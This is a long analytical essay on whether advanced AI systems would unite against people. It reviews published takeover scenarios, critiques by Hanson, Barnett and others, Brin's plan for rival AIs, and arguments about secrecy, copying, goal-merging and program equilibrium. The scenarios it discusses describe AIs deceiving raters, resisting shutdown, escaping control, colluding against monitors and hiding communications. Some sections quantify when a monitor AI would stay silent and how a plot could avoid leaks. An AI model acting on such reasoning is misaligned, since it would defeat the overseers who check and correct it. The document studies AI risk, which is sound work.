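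People disagree at almost every stage of *AI 2027*. OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, while less worried colleagues reply that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. Someone leaks the team's memo to the press, and foreign governments demand a pause. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which leads to human extinction. In the slowdown ending, where humanity survives, two votes change and the committee decides 6–4 the other way. When China later offers major concessions in return for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees with them.

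*AI 2027* justifies the division among people better than the unity of the machines. The evidence against Agent-4 is ambiguous, and anyone who stops alone expects to lose the race, so people could be divided without being foolish or wicked.

Yet people don't stay divided. By the end of 2027, American politics is friendlier and less partisan, partly because of Agent-5's advice, and two years later the rival governments sign a peace treaty. The machines propose the terms, which put a single AI in charge of both countries' chips, so the two governments complete the takeover by cooperating.

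### A second scenario with more rivals

A researcher working with the AI Futures Project, the group behind the original scenario, later wrote a variation in which OpenBrain has close competitors. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three American companies are nearly level, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. One company's AI, Elara-3, is aligned and helps the United States. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it, then joins forces with DeepCent's misaligned AI. Neither can seize power alone, so each has a reason not to betray the other.

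The two allies estimate their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%. They try to provoke a world war to improve it, fail, and negotiate with Elara-3 instead. The misaligned AIs get three quarters of outer space, while people keep the Earth and the remaining quarter. With one capable AI on the human side, the story ends in compromise rather than extinction, but the author also made alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent, so the different ending can't be attributed to that AI alone.

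In the commentary after the story, Kokotajlo writes that he had not previously thought carefully about two misaligned AIs deciding whether to cooperate in circumstances like these, where one has been stolen and handed to the other. He chose the branch in which the deal holds largely because it was easier to model. He tried two other endings before returning to Consensus-1, and could not tell whether returning to it reflected "some genuinely interesting feature of reality" or his own lack of imagination.

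### Sable and Alex

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a simpler story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, on 200,000 processors at once. Sable works out that it could achieve more of its goals outside its makers' control, so it escapes. Its copies hack computers, raise money and recruit people, and eventually release an engineered disease. The survivors come to depend on AI for treatment and labour, and Sable builds up its own machinery until it no longer needs people.

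Sable has one will throughout, so the story assumes unity rather than arguing for it. Yudkowsky and Soares present it as one illustration of how things could go. Their main argument is that a far more capable opponent will win somehow, just as a strong chess program will beat an amateur even though nobody can predict the moves. The argument requires that copies of the winning system not work against each other. Rival AIs don't have to cooperate if one gets far enough ahead.

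Ajeya Cotra, who then worked on AI forecasting at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a more detailed argument in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). In her scenario, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex by rewarding it when people rate its work highly. The raters make mistakes, so Alex does best by pleasing them, which sometimes means deceiving them. It behaves well as long as Magma can correct it. Magma then deploys a huge number of copies to do research, which soon moves too fast for people to follow. The copies can then get more of what training taught them to pursue by taking control from people.

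Barnett objects that Cotra sometimes uses "Alex" for a single copy and sometimes for the whole coalition of copies. He argues that if the copies don't form a natural coalition, the shared name hides a gap in the argument.

Most of Cotra's argument still holds if "Alex" always means one copy. Her account of training concerns what a single model learns, and since the copies start with the same learned parameters, they would all share any tendency to deceive. The argument has a gap at the last step, when many copies must act against people without any of them exposing the others. Copies with the same tendencies don't necessarily have the same interests. If each wants a high reward for itself, a copy whose job is to catch the others might do better by reporting them. It would stay quiet only if it expected the takeover to succeed and expected to benefit from it, and the chance of success depends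 on what the other copies do.

If training instead gives Alex a goal about the state of the world, every copy pursues the same outcome and the gap Barnett identified is much smaller. Cotra's conclusion therefore depends on what kind of goal Alex acquires, which nobody can currently predict with confidence. Even if the copies form no coalition, her argument still implies an economy that runs on deceptive AIs, which would be dangerous but not yet a takeover.

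### Fodor's and Buterin's criticisms

Other critics of these scenarios accept that the machines would act together but doubt that they would be so powerful. In 2022, James Fodor criticised Cotra's essay, along with texts by Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, on the Effective Altruism Forum. He doubted that an AI could speed up science as much as they suggest, since the number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years without an obvious acceleration in progress. He also doubted that it could quickly build new weapons. He pointed out that the F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to full production, and that new technology needs factories, materials and experiments as well as intelligence. Nor did he think an AI was likely to win the loyalty of large numbers of people.

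Fodor doesn't discuss unity, but his objection matters for it because a takeover that takes years and requires many helpers gives every participant more opportunities to expose the plan. One reply under his post agreed that researchers had neglected the subject, but argued that a society of AIs would exchange and develop ideas much faster than a human one. The race ending of *AI 2027*, written three years later, partly avoids the problem because its AIs build their factories in the open, with government support, and wait until 2030 to attack.

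Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to that scenario in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objected that the leading AI becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argued that a world with technology advanced enough to create the final plague should also have much better air filtering, disease detection and computer security. But he said such defences would work only under several conditions, including that local authorities run physical security and are not all "puppets of Consensus-1". His argument therefore depends on the machines being divided, because defensive AI would not protect people if the attacker controlled it.

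Kokotajlo answered that such measures might prevent a single decisive strike, but would not win the war that followed. France could protect its power grid from hacking and still lose to a robot army built by the combined industries of America and China. He agreed that the United States could build up its forces so that they would hold up even if OpenBrain's AIs turned out to be misaligned, but he thought it would not. Doing so would slow it down in the race with China, officials would already trust OpenBrain's AIs, and those AIs would lobby against it. On this account, the machines end up united largely because governments choose to put one supplier's AI in charge of everything.

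One participant in the discussion thought that even if governments did use several suppliers, AIs with completely separate histories might all be misaligned and conspire to divide the spoils. Another asked why they would conspire with each other rather than with a group of people, since any one faction could expose the rest. Kokotajlo invited the sceptics, including Buterin, to write scenarios of their own.

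### Losing control without a machine conspiracy

Two other well-known accounts have no unified AI actor. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ways in which people might lose control. The first arises because it is easier to train AI on what people can measure than on what they want. A police force might use AI to reduce reported crimes, and the AI might do this partly by discouraging reports. A company's AI might raise profits on paper while hiding problems from investors and regulators. People would notice some of these failures and correct them with better measures, which more capable systems would then learn to satisfy in new ways. Human judgement would gradually lose influence over where society was going, and there might never be a moment when people could clearly see that they had lost control.

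In Christiano's second account, some AIs do seek influence. Training can favour them by accident, because a system that seeks influence has reason to perform well in training. These systems spread through the economy and mostly behave as intended. Then a war, a cyberattack or some other shock puts many of them in unfamiliar situations, and some stop doing their jobs. The resulting disruption causes other systems to fail too, until people can no longer recover control. This can happen without any agreement among the AIs if they have similar weaknesses and depend on the same institutions, much as banks with similar investments can fail together.

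In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a scenario without even the influence-seeking AIs. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create and spread it. If AI takes over these roles, the pressure to keep people satisfied weakens, even if each AI does what its owner asks. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies, for instance, depends less on its citizens, much as some oil-rich states do now.

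These changes reinforce one another. Companies that rely on AI grow richer and can lobby for laws that suit them, while AI-made culture makes the new arrangements seem normal. Any company or country that refuses to take part falls behind its competitors. The argument's weak point is that obedient AIs could also help people notice the problem and negotiate a way out. Kulveit and colleagues have to assume that competition would outpace such efforts. They give reasons to fear this but don't estimate how likely it is.

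### Which scenarios need united machines

The scenarios differ most in what would happen if a capable AI sided with people, as Hanson and Barnett think some would.

| Scenario | What the machines must share | Effect of one capable AI siding with people |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Goals among copies, then a bargain between rivals | It could expose the plot or force a compromise |
| Sable | One goal across all copies | Small, unless it acted early and was about as capable |
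| Alex | A plan among copies | One copy's report could expose the others |
| *What failure looks like*, first account | Nothing beyond poorly chosen targets | Small, since there is no plot to expose |
| *What failure looks like*, second account | Similar weaknesses | It could give warning and help with recovery |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Nothing | Small, as long as companies and states keep competing |

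The objection that machines would not act as one is therefore strongest against Cotra's last step and the bargain with DeepCent-2. It is weaker against the Sable scenario, which requires only one system to pull ahead, and barely applies to the scenario from Kulveit and colleagues. These differences do not show that any of the scenarios is likely.

Takeover stories that rely less on the machines being united rely more on people being divided. Sable could defeat a fairly cooperative humanity, whereas gradual disempowerment would stall if companies and governments could agree to stop competing. Dividing the machines among many rival owners, as some critics of machine unity would like, could protect people from Sable but make gradual disempowerment harder to prevent.

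## Whether AI systems would be on the same side

Spreading powerful AI among many owners protects people from a single runaway system only if the owners' AIs don't join forces. Secrecy, copying and merging affect whether they could, but that ability would matter little if they had no motive to unite. Critics of the idea that AIs would act as one mostly deny that they would have such a motive.

### Hanson on othering

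In Quillette, Robin Hanson defines othering as an attempt to present a united front. A group that expects a conflict, or sees a chance to dominate, stops trading and exchanging ideas with outsiders the way its members do with each other. On this account, people are trying to unite against AIs that have made no such attempt. Hanson thinks othering is usually a mistake, because over the last few centuries societies have mostly gained more from trading with their enemies than from isolating or destroying them.

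Hanson's evidence that people are othering AIs comes from more than a dozen recorded conversations about AI risk. According to *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, people who feel more partial to humans also tend to expect AIs to be more selfish and deceptive, "less varied", and more willing and able to coordinate a violent revolution. Hanson argues that these beliefs have no obvious reason to go together unless partiality causes them.

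Another possible reason is that the beliefs support one another. Someone who concludes that training will give AIs similar and harmful goals has grounds to expect the AIs to cooperate, and may therefore become more partial to humans. Hanson accepts that causes can run in both directions, and conversations with people who already hold firm views can't show which direction matters more.

In his piece for the collection by Brin and colleagues, he also traces the partiality to evolution, which he says gave creatures rivalry towards those who compete with them now and nurture towards their descendants. He counts advanced AIs as descendants because they don't exist yet and will inherit a great deal from people. He compares them to future settlers in space, who may one day compete with people on Earth, though that would be little reason to enslave them in advance. The comparison assumes that AIs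 will take after us in the ways we care about, which his opponents doubt.

Hanson's argument doesn't depend entirely on AIs being likeable. Working adults could band together to kill all retired people and take their property. He thinks they refrain mainly because of the law, social disapproval and fear that a later coalition would do the same to them, and that AIs would have similar reasons for restraint. His 2022 essay *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* adds that competition limits most of the harm people do to each other. An army has to worry about other armies, and a bad landlord loses tenants to a better one. Clever AIs would compete with other clever AIs, and people would have AI advisers.

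In the example of the retired people, though, workers expect to grow old, so each of them has a personal interest in a rule that protects the old. AIs have no such interest in a rule that protects humans, because they don't expect to become human. They might still want a general rule against seizing property, but they could also adopt one that protected only AIs, much as the laws of slaveholding societies protected only the property of free people.

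### Carlsmith's answer

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's charge as an argument. People who worry about AI fear future AIs far more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone or make the future worthless. Hanson holds that AIs are no worse than future humans in either respect. If he is right, the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group. Carlsmith thinks the argument depends on this comparison, and that Hanson hasn't done enough to support it.

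Fear of someone different can be reasonable. If a man likes to murder people, his neighbours are right to want to keep him from gaining power. Carlsmith also points out that the people most worried about AI, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, object to what AIs would do rather than to their being made of silicon, and are generally willing to care about the welfare of any AI that can feel.

Hanson expects AIs to behave roughly like people because companies will build them to fill jobs designed for people. Carlsmith replies that an AI could fit into the economy without values much like ours. He also thinks Hanson assumes too readily that laws would keep protecting people once AIs held most of the physical power. A law against killing retired people, for example, works because someone stronger than the killers is prepared to enforce it.

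Hanson also argues that human values will drift too, so even without AI our distant descendants might horrify us. Carlsmith doubts that human values would change quite so much. But if they did, he says, anyone who cared about the future would have a reason to want more control over it, which is the opposite of what Hanson recommends. Carlsmith is uneasy about such control, and in the next essay of the series he says that Hanson is "pointing at a real discomfort", though parts of the critique don't convince him.

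### Barnett's comparison with smart people

Carlsmith's answer is about how dangerous AIs would be, but dangerous AIs might still be enemies of one another. Matthew Barnett made this point in his comment under *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*. He thinks Hanson also denies that AIs would form a natural coalition, and that Carlsmith had not dealt with that part of the argument.

Barnett says that smart people have never united against everyone else because they have little "class consciousness" and uniting would do little to further their different aims. A smart lawyer, for example, has more in common with her clients than with a smart burglar. Barnett expects the same of AIs, so that future power struggles would have people and AIs on both sides.

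Barnett sees no strong reason to assume, as many takeover stories do, that an AI trained by a company to catch deception in other AIs would join a deceiving AI once it found one. The monitor need not think of itself as "an AI" in a fight against "the humans", so it would need some other motive to abandon what it was trained to do.

An AI monitor might have a reason not to report another AI's deception. If training accidentally gave the deceiving AI a harmful goal, similar training may have given the monitor one too, and the monitor could then stay silent because the deception served its own purposes. Barnett's argument removes kinship as a reason for AIs to collude, but not self-interest. A commenter replying to him makes a related objection, that he assumes a world with many robustly aligned AIs. Without them, the commenter says, AIs might not form a unified coalition, but the result could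 look much the same to humans.

The comparison with smart people also has a weakness, because AIs are a more distinct group. It is usually easy to tell whether something is an AI, but often hard to say who counts as smart. The law currently treats all AIs as property, whereas nobody owns smart people as a class or can switch them off. Groups with clear boundaries and a common legal status, such as nobles or colonial settlers, have acted together much more often than smart people have. Barnett may be right that AIs would not start out with a sense of common identity, but they would have more basis for developing one than smart people do.

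### Why outsiders look united

Barnett says that the picture of AIs as one side reflects out-group homogeneity. In the classic experiment on this, published in 1980, the psychologists George Quattrone and Edward Jones showed students at Princeton and Rutgers a video of a student making a simple choice, such as whether to wait alone or with other people. Some viewers believed that the student went to their own university, and others believed that he went to the other one. The viewers then estimated how many students at his university would make the same choice.

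Viewers generalised more from one student to his whole university when he came from a university other than their own, especially if they had no strong expectations beforehand. Because the experiment included students from both Rutgers and Princeton, a real difference in how uniform the two student bodies are can't easily explain the result.

Applying this finding to AIs is an inference, though it gives a reason to expect that people who see one AI lie will be too quick to conclude that AIs in general lie. But AIs may be more alike than people are. Two instances of the same model have the same learned parameters, so someone who expects them to behave alike may have good reason to. The bias is more likely to mislead people about AIs from different developers.

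Seeing a group's members as alike is different from believing that they follow a common plan. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that governments tend to make the second mistake, seeing other states as more centralised and better coordinated than they are. Officials know about the muddle and compromise behind their own side's actions, but they see only the results of the other side's decisions, and it is natural to read a series of results as a plan.

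During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane on 27 October 1962 without permission from Moscow, and some of President Kennedy's advisers took the attack for a deliberate escalation by the Soviet government. The same day, another American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained that his forces could have taken it for a bomber.

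Jervis wrote about states, so applying his account to AIs is again an inference, though a fairly natural one. People mostly see what AI systems do and know little about how they came to do it. If several systems failed in the same week, some observers would suspect a plot even if the failures were unrelated.

Both biases are reasons to distrust the feeling that AIs must be on one side, but neither proves that AIs would be divided. States sometimes do have secret plans, and an official who dismissed every sign of one as a misperception would eventually miss a real one. The question stays open until someone gives a reason why AIs would or wouldn't be on the same side.

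### Similar training and similar goals

Similar training is one reason AI systems might be on the same side. Developers train their models on much of the same text and then use similar methods to reward the answers they want. If those methods tend to produce a particular unwanted goal, AIs from competing companies might all acquire it.

Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether an AI might behave well during training in order to gain power later. It discusses two ways AIs could end up on the same side. They might work together despite having different values, or their values might be similar by default. In the second case, an AI could help a future model escape human control without first passing on its own goals, since it would expect that model to have much the same goals anyway.

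The report also gives a reason to expect the opposite. Training may shape an AI's motives so strongly that AIs with different training differ more than people ever do. People have much the same bodies and needs whatever their upbringing, while a developer can train one model to trade shares and another to comfort the bereaved. The Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* argues that AIs will specialise as markets grow, and that specialists pursue different practical aims. An AI may come to want such an aim for its own sake, even if it began as a means to something else.

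AIs with identical goals can still be on opposite sides. Francis I of France supposedly said that he and the emperor Charles V were in perfect agreement, since both of them wanted Milan. AIs that each want a high reward for themselves, like some versions of Cotra's Alex, are in the same position. But two AIs that both wanted as many mathematical problems solved as possible, no matter by whom, would have good reason to cooperate.

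So similar training would unite AIs against people only if it gave them a goal of the second kind, and if that goal required taking something from people. Even a small remaining difference between their goals could make AIs rivals if each wanted to use every available resource for its own purpose. AIs with more modest aims could divide the resources and leave each other alone.

### A shared interest in fewer restrictions

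AIs with nothing else in common might still all want people to stop restricting them. Many readers find this motive in stories of robot revolts. The Foresight Institute's chapter cites the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued that almost any advanced intelligence would want to keep existing and acquire more resources, whatever its final goals. If he is right, human control would be an obstacle even to AIs with very different goals.

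But a common obstacle is only a weak reason to cooperate. Each AI wants its own restrictions removed, but might prefer its rivals to keep theirs. People could exploit this by offering one AI more freedom in return for information about the others, as prison guards do when they recruit informers, even though every prisoner would like to get out. Each AI would also be tempted to let others take the risks, because it would benefit from a successful revolt even if it stayed out.

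These obstacles would shrink as people's position weakened. A government that could no longer switch an AI off couldn't reward it by promising to leave it on, and would have less and less to offer an informer.

Hanson accepts that grievances could cause a revolt. In Quillette, he says enslaved AIs might cause great death and destruction, so people should avoid enslaving any AI that could plausibly resent it. He thinks freeing them would cost their owners little, because AIs are easy to copy and competition among them would keep their wages close to the cost of running them. In his view, the main danger is that people will be too frightened to free them.

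This would remove a reason for AIs to unite, but also some of people's control over AIs that turned out to have harmful goals. Hanson can recommend it because he expects law and competition to restrain free AIs. Someone who shares Carlsmith's doubts about law would see it as giving up the best safeguard while it still works.

### Brin's plan for rival AIs

David Brin wants people to make sure that AIs have reasons to oppose each other. In a collection by Brin and colleagues, he rejects three clichés about AI: feudal castles run by companies and governments, a spreading blob, and a single Skynet. He thinks none of them would give AIs those reasons.

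The castles are the most surprising item on this list, because competing owners would already put many AIs on different sides. Brin objects that the owners compete but the AIs themselves can't, as long as a corporation or a politburo controls them. An owner has little reason to let its AI expose faults that would embarrass the company.

His alternative is what he calls reciprocal accountability, the arrangement by which lawyers, businesses and scientists keep a check on one another. In his 2023 blog post, Brin describes three steps:

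1. Give the most powerful AIs incentives to become separate individuals.
2. Reward them, for instance with memory or processing power, for exposing each other's faults.
3. Let the ones that grow more capable and behave benevolently reproduce, by splitting into smaller AIs that can compete fairly.

Anyone who wants to do business with an AI could also demand identification from it, as people do with each other.

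The second step does not require AIs to be good. A lawyer can expose an opponent's false claim purely to win the case. An AI seeking more memory could likewise expose another AI's false claim to get it, provided people could check the accusation once they were shown where to look. If they couldn't, a dishonest AI could earn rewards by inventing faults, and people would need another AI they already trusted to judge the dispute.

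The reward would also have to be worth more than joining the plot. Suppose an AI would get something worth S to it if the plot succeeded and would lose L if the plot failed. If the plot's chance of success is p as long as the AI keeps quiet, a reward R makes reporting the better choice when

R > pS − (1 − p)L.

If the AI values its share of a successful plot (S) at 100 and its loss from a failed one (L) at 20, a 10% chance of success makes the right-hand side −8, so the AI should report the plot even for no reward. At 90%, the right-hand side is 88, and people would have to offer nearly as much as the plotters. The numbers are invented, and an AI that distrusted the plotters would value its share less. But the example shows why Brin's plan works best while AIs are still weak and people need it least.

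The third step depends much more on trust. To reward benevolence, people must tell a benevolent AI from one that is pretending, and anyone who could do that reliably would have solved a large part of the alignment problem. A mistake would also be harmful, because the AI that best deceived its judges would have the most offspring.

Brin's readers raised some of these problems. In the post, Brin quotes one who feared an arms race between AIs and said that competition needs rules and referees, and Brin agrees. In the comments, another reader posted a chatbot's objection that some AIs might be less willing than others to take part in the monitoring. Brin answered that human societies have plenty of clever criminals too. He expects some AIs to cheat, and says that "there comes a point when you must trust your children."

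So the plan needs only some AIs to be trustworthy, at least by the time people can no longer check the accusations or control the rewards. Brin (2026) still recommends it and calls reciprocal competition the only method that ever tamed human predators. But in his book about AI, *AiLIEN MINDS*, he also doubts that teaching ethics to AIs will work. He says they see countless counterexamples in their training data and "collude and manipulate for advantage" when they have the power to act. AIs that readily collude would be poor watchdogs unless the incentives were very good.

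A blog post called *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (artificial superintelligences) describes a balance among AIs that would require no trust. Any AI that tried to dominate the world would expect other AIs to attack it, even if none of them cared about people, so it would keep its use of resources low enough to escape notice. This might deter a lone AI from openly grabbing power. It offers people less protection against a joint attempt, because the AIs that would otherwise act as a deterrent would be taking part.

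### What "plural, social" intelligence would mean

Evans and colleagues expect advanced AI to be "plural, social" and closely connected with people. They base this on a finding about existing models and a much broader argument from history. The finding is better supported than the historical argument.

A study by Kim and colleagues found internal debates in the written reasoning that models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce before they answer. Evans and Agüera y Arcas, who also wrote the essay, worked on the study. Accuracy improved when the researchers deliberately encouraged such debates, so the debates seem to be a cause of better answers as well as a sign of them. Nobody had trained the models to reason this way, and the conversational habits also grew when developers rewarded a basic model only for correct answers.

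A model can argue with itself and still act as one, so the study provides no evidence on whether it would side with another company's model in a conflict with people.

Evans and colleagues base their forecast about society on the past. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew larger. Language then allowed people to pass on knowledge, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members fully understood. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, didn't need to know how the whole economy worked. Since each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new form of social organisation, Evans and colleagues expect the next to come from mixed societies of people and AIs.

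This is a reasonable guess, but the earlier leaps all involved creatures with separate bodies and lives. A person who joins a bureaucracy still has a family to feed and can still take bribes. Copies of an AI may have no such private interests, so a society of them could have much less internal conflict than any human society. Human societies have also acted as one towards outsiders despite their internal divisions. Sumer's cities sent out armies even though their scribes, priests and merchants no doubt quarrelled.

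The essay's description of mixed teams is its better contribution to the question of sides. If one person directs many AIs, or one AI serves many people, an AI may work mostly with people whose aims it shares and against AIs that serve someone else. Conflicts might then follow the other lines that Barnett expects. For example, two companies in a lawsuit would each have human lawyers and AIs, and neither company's AIs would have an obvious reason to help the other's.

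Evans and colleagues don't assume this will happen by itself. They want governments to have AIs with values such as fairness and due process to check the AIs of companies and of other branches of government. A labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring software for discrimination, for instance. They compare this to a court, which works because the roles of judge and lawyer are well defined, whoever fills them. But a court also needs a judge who isn't secretly working for one of the parties. Like Brin's plan, their plan would try to keep AIs on different sides, and it would need some AIs that do their jobs honestly.

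### When divided AIs still harm people

Disagreement among AIs helps people only if it gives some powerful AI a reason to protect them. Human wars have occasionally been good for wildlife, but neither side was fighting for the animals, and the animals had no influence over the terms of peace.

Enemies can also help the same third party for different reasons. After China and the Soviet Union fell out in the early 1960s, American officials had good evidence that communism was not one united movement. But both countries kept arming North Vietnam against the United States, partly because neither wanted the other to have more influence there. Competing AIs might similarly each take land, energy or political power from people, because an AI that held back would fall behind its rivals. They could do this without any agreement, even if they were intensely hostile to each other.

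Hanson would answer that law protects the weak even when nobody powerful cares about them. He thinks AIs would need law to keep the peace among themselves, and that the same rules could protect people. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* replies that AIs able to merge would not need such laws. AIs that couldn't merge would probably still want some legal order, but people would be included only if they were useful enough or had an AI ally that insisted on it. A single reliable ally with enough power might help people more than any number of conflicts among the other AIs.

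## Whether AI systems could coordinate better than people

AIs that would gain from joining forces against people would still have to find each other, agree on a plan and keep it secret. Human conspiracies often fail to stay secret. Anyone who learns of the plan can expose it, whether from conscience, fear or hope of a reward, and the plotters cannot make that person forget it.

### How secrecy depends on numbers

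A plan quickly becomes harder to keep secret as more AIs learn of it. Suppose, for illustration, that each AI that hears of the plan has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. If n AIs know, the plan stays secret with probability 0.99^n, which is about 37% for 100 AIs and 0.004% for 1,000.

If the AIs are all copies of one model and always decide alike, they make only one decision, so the plan has a 99% chance of staying secret however many of them know. With five model families, each deciding as a block but independently of the others, the chance is 0.99^5, or 95%.

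| AIs that know | All independent | Five families | All alike | All alike, with rare slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95% | 99% | 36% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 95% | 99% | 0.004% |

In the last column, the copies share one decision, but each also has a separate 0.1% chance of exposing the plan, by accident or because of its particular situation. With 10,000 copies, at least one would almost certainly expose it. The dispute is therefore about how correlated the decisions of AIs are, and for very large groups the correlation would have to be almost perfect. Current models generate text partly at random, so even identical copies can answer the same question differently.

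AIs whose choices are correlated won't necessarily keep a plot secret, either. The 99% comes from the assumption that a copy would almost never report. If a model would report half the time, a plot among its copies has a 50% chance of staying secret, and a plot among five such families of copies has a 3% chance. *LessDoom*, a reply to *AI 2027*, counts four companies with roughly equal models, adds a possible Chinese competitor, and argues that a plotting AI would have to hide from the others or win them over. These five companies protect people well if their AIs are inclined to report each other, but hardly at all otherwise.

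Plotters can also limit how many participants know the plan. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. An AI could likewise give other copies of itself harmless-looking pieces of a plan. But one of the people who did know about the bomb, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed its design to the Soviet Union.

### Karnofsky's army of copies

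In his essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky used Cotra's estimates of computing costs to calculate that whoever trained the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year on the same computers. That number is equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, combines the past decade's trends in hardware, investment and algorithms. If these trends lasted another ten years, developers could run about ten billion AI instances for every one they can run today. The report warns that the trends may slow and that more advanced AIs may each need much more computing power.

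In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs mostly behave well until they see an opportunity, as people under a hated government often do before a revolution. They acquire a "headquarters", meaning computers and factories that people can't easily shut down. They might get it by recruiting human helpers to rent property, or by making a company's servers appear to be doing their normal work. From there, they build weapons and infiltrate other computers until they can win an open fight. He thinks people might notice a headquarters gathering resources without realising how dangerous it was.

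Karnofsky explicitly assumes that the AIs coordinate. He aims to show what would follow if they did, and he leaves for later whether they would coordinate. In the comments under the essay, he said he would feel "extremely nervous" if his main argument against the danger were that hostile AIs would fail to team up.

One commenter pointed out that the AIs would need human helpers at first and might have to compete for them. Human helpers would also make secrecy harder, because even if every copy of the AI makes the same decisions, each person it recruits decides independently and could expose the plot. A plot by identical AIs that needs 100 human accomplices would be hard to keep secret for much the same reason as a plot among 100 people.

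### What copying changes

A developer can retrain one model and send the result to millions of instances, changing them all at once. No army or church can do that to its members. This is probably the greatest advantage AIs have over people as conspirators, and it doesn't require intelligence beyond the human level.

One participant in a forum debate on AI coordination imagined the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann copied into software, with billions of copies at work around the world. The participant was unsure what would happen if the copies decided that they should be in charge. They would understand each other extremely well and agree about a great deal. But each would have its own job and acquaintances, and if each wanted to be the one in charge, they would soon be at odds.

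Barnett makes a similar objection about AI. He expects several competing companies to train their own models, and developers to adapt each model into many versions for different work. He also sees no strong argument that copies would automatically side with each other. They might have indexical preferences, which refer to whoever holds them, as when each copy of Cotra's Alex wants a high reward for itself.

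Copies of an AI system have a very good way to predict each other, because each can consider what it would do in the other's place. This helps them coordinate only if each concludes that the other will cooperate. A copy that concludes it would betray a partner for a large enough reward should expect its partner to do the same.

### Speed and shared memory

AIs can exchange messages much faster than people can, and a faster plot has less time to leak. If a plot has a 1% chance of being exposed each day, it has only a 3% chance of staying secret for a year, but a 93% chance of staying secret for a week. Speed helps less when the plan includes physical work such as building factories, which takes time however fast the AIs communicate.

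Fast communication also leaves records. *LessDoom* argues that a memory shared by many copies of a misaligned AI could reveal its plans to people, who could then correct it. This depends on whether people can read the memory, and in *AI 2027* they can't until OpenBrain makes the copies communicate in English. A company that lets its AIs communicate in a form nobody understands gives up this safeguard, and may be tempted to if the AIs work faster that way.

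### Merging goals

Human allies have separate interests, so they need contracts, courts or threats to hold an alliance together. AIs might avoid this by becoming one system. In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list on advanced AI, Wei Dai (2008) began with two companies choosing whether to trade or merge. Companies that trade must bargain, enforce contracts and cope with what each hides from the other. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get managers and employees to serve the owners. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive to AIs.

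In the simplest version, each AI has a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome according to how much the AI wants it. If the two functions are A and B, the AIs build a successor that maximises

wA + (1 − w)B,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that settles whose goals count for more when they conflict. The successor has no partner to cheat, because it wants the combined outcome for its own sake.

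But current AI systems are neural networks, vast sets of numbers adjusted in training, and nobody has found a separate part that holds their goals. There may not be one. When a commenter raised this, Dai replied that AIs wouldn't need to write their goals down as a formula, and might only have to isolate the parts of their networks that encode those goals. If some AIs had goals that were easy to separate, they could merge, and might outcompete AIs that couldn't.

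Dai's reply shows that merging is possible in principle, but the AIs would have to identify their own goals correctly and then build a new system that reliably pursued the mixture. This is a version of the alignment problem, which people have not solved. The AIs would also have to agree on the weighting, w. Each could gain by exaggerating its power or misrepresenting what it wanted, and negotiations between people often fail for the same reasons.

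Developers already merge models by averaging their weights, usually when the models were derived from the same original model. Another forum participant pointed this out after Barnett claimed that current AIs can't merge. Barnett replied that he had meant two agents becoming one that pursues what both wanted, and he doubts that averaging would reliably achieve this.

Dai's later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, raises a problem for safety researchers who want AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people shut it down or change it. A corrigible AI apparently couldn't merge with one that refused human control, since the merged system can't both accept and refuse that control. If merging brings a large advantage, corrigible AIs would miss out on it, and developers who cared more about winning than about safety would have a reason to make AIs that weren't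 corrigible. Still, people might persuade an AI that can't join a merger to report one.

### Reading one another's code

AIs that stay separate might still trust each other if each could check what the other was going to do. Game theorists have studied this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In one version, the players submit computer programs that can read each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate.

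The simplest cooperative program cooperates with an exact copy of itself and betrays any other program. If both players submit it, neither can gain by submitting a different program instead, so the pair is called a program equilibrium. The arrangement is fragile, because a single extra space in one of the programs would make them betray each other.

A more flexible program looks for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. When two such programs meet, neither seems able to cooperate until the other does. A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves this. Under the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P is provable, each program will find the proof and cooperate, which makes P true. The system can prove this fact about the programs, so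 by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Given enough time to search, both programs find a proof and cooperate.

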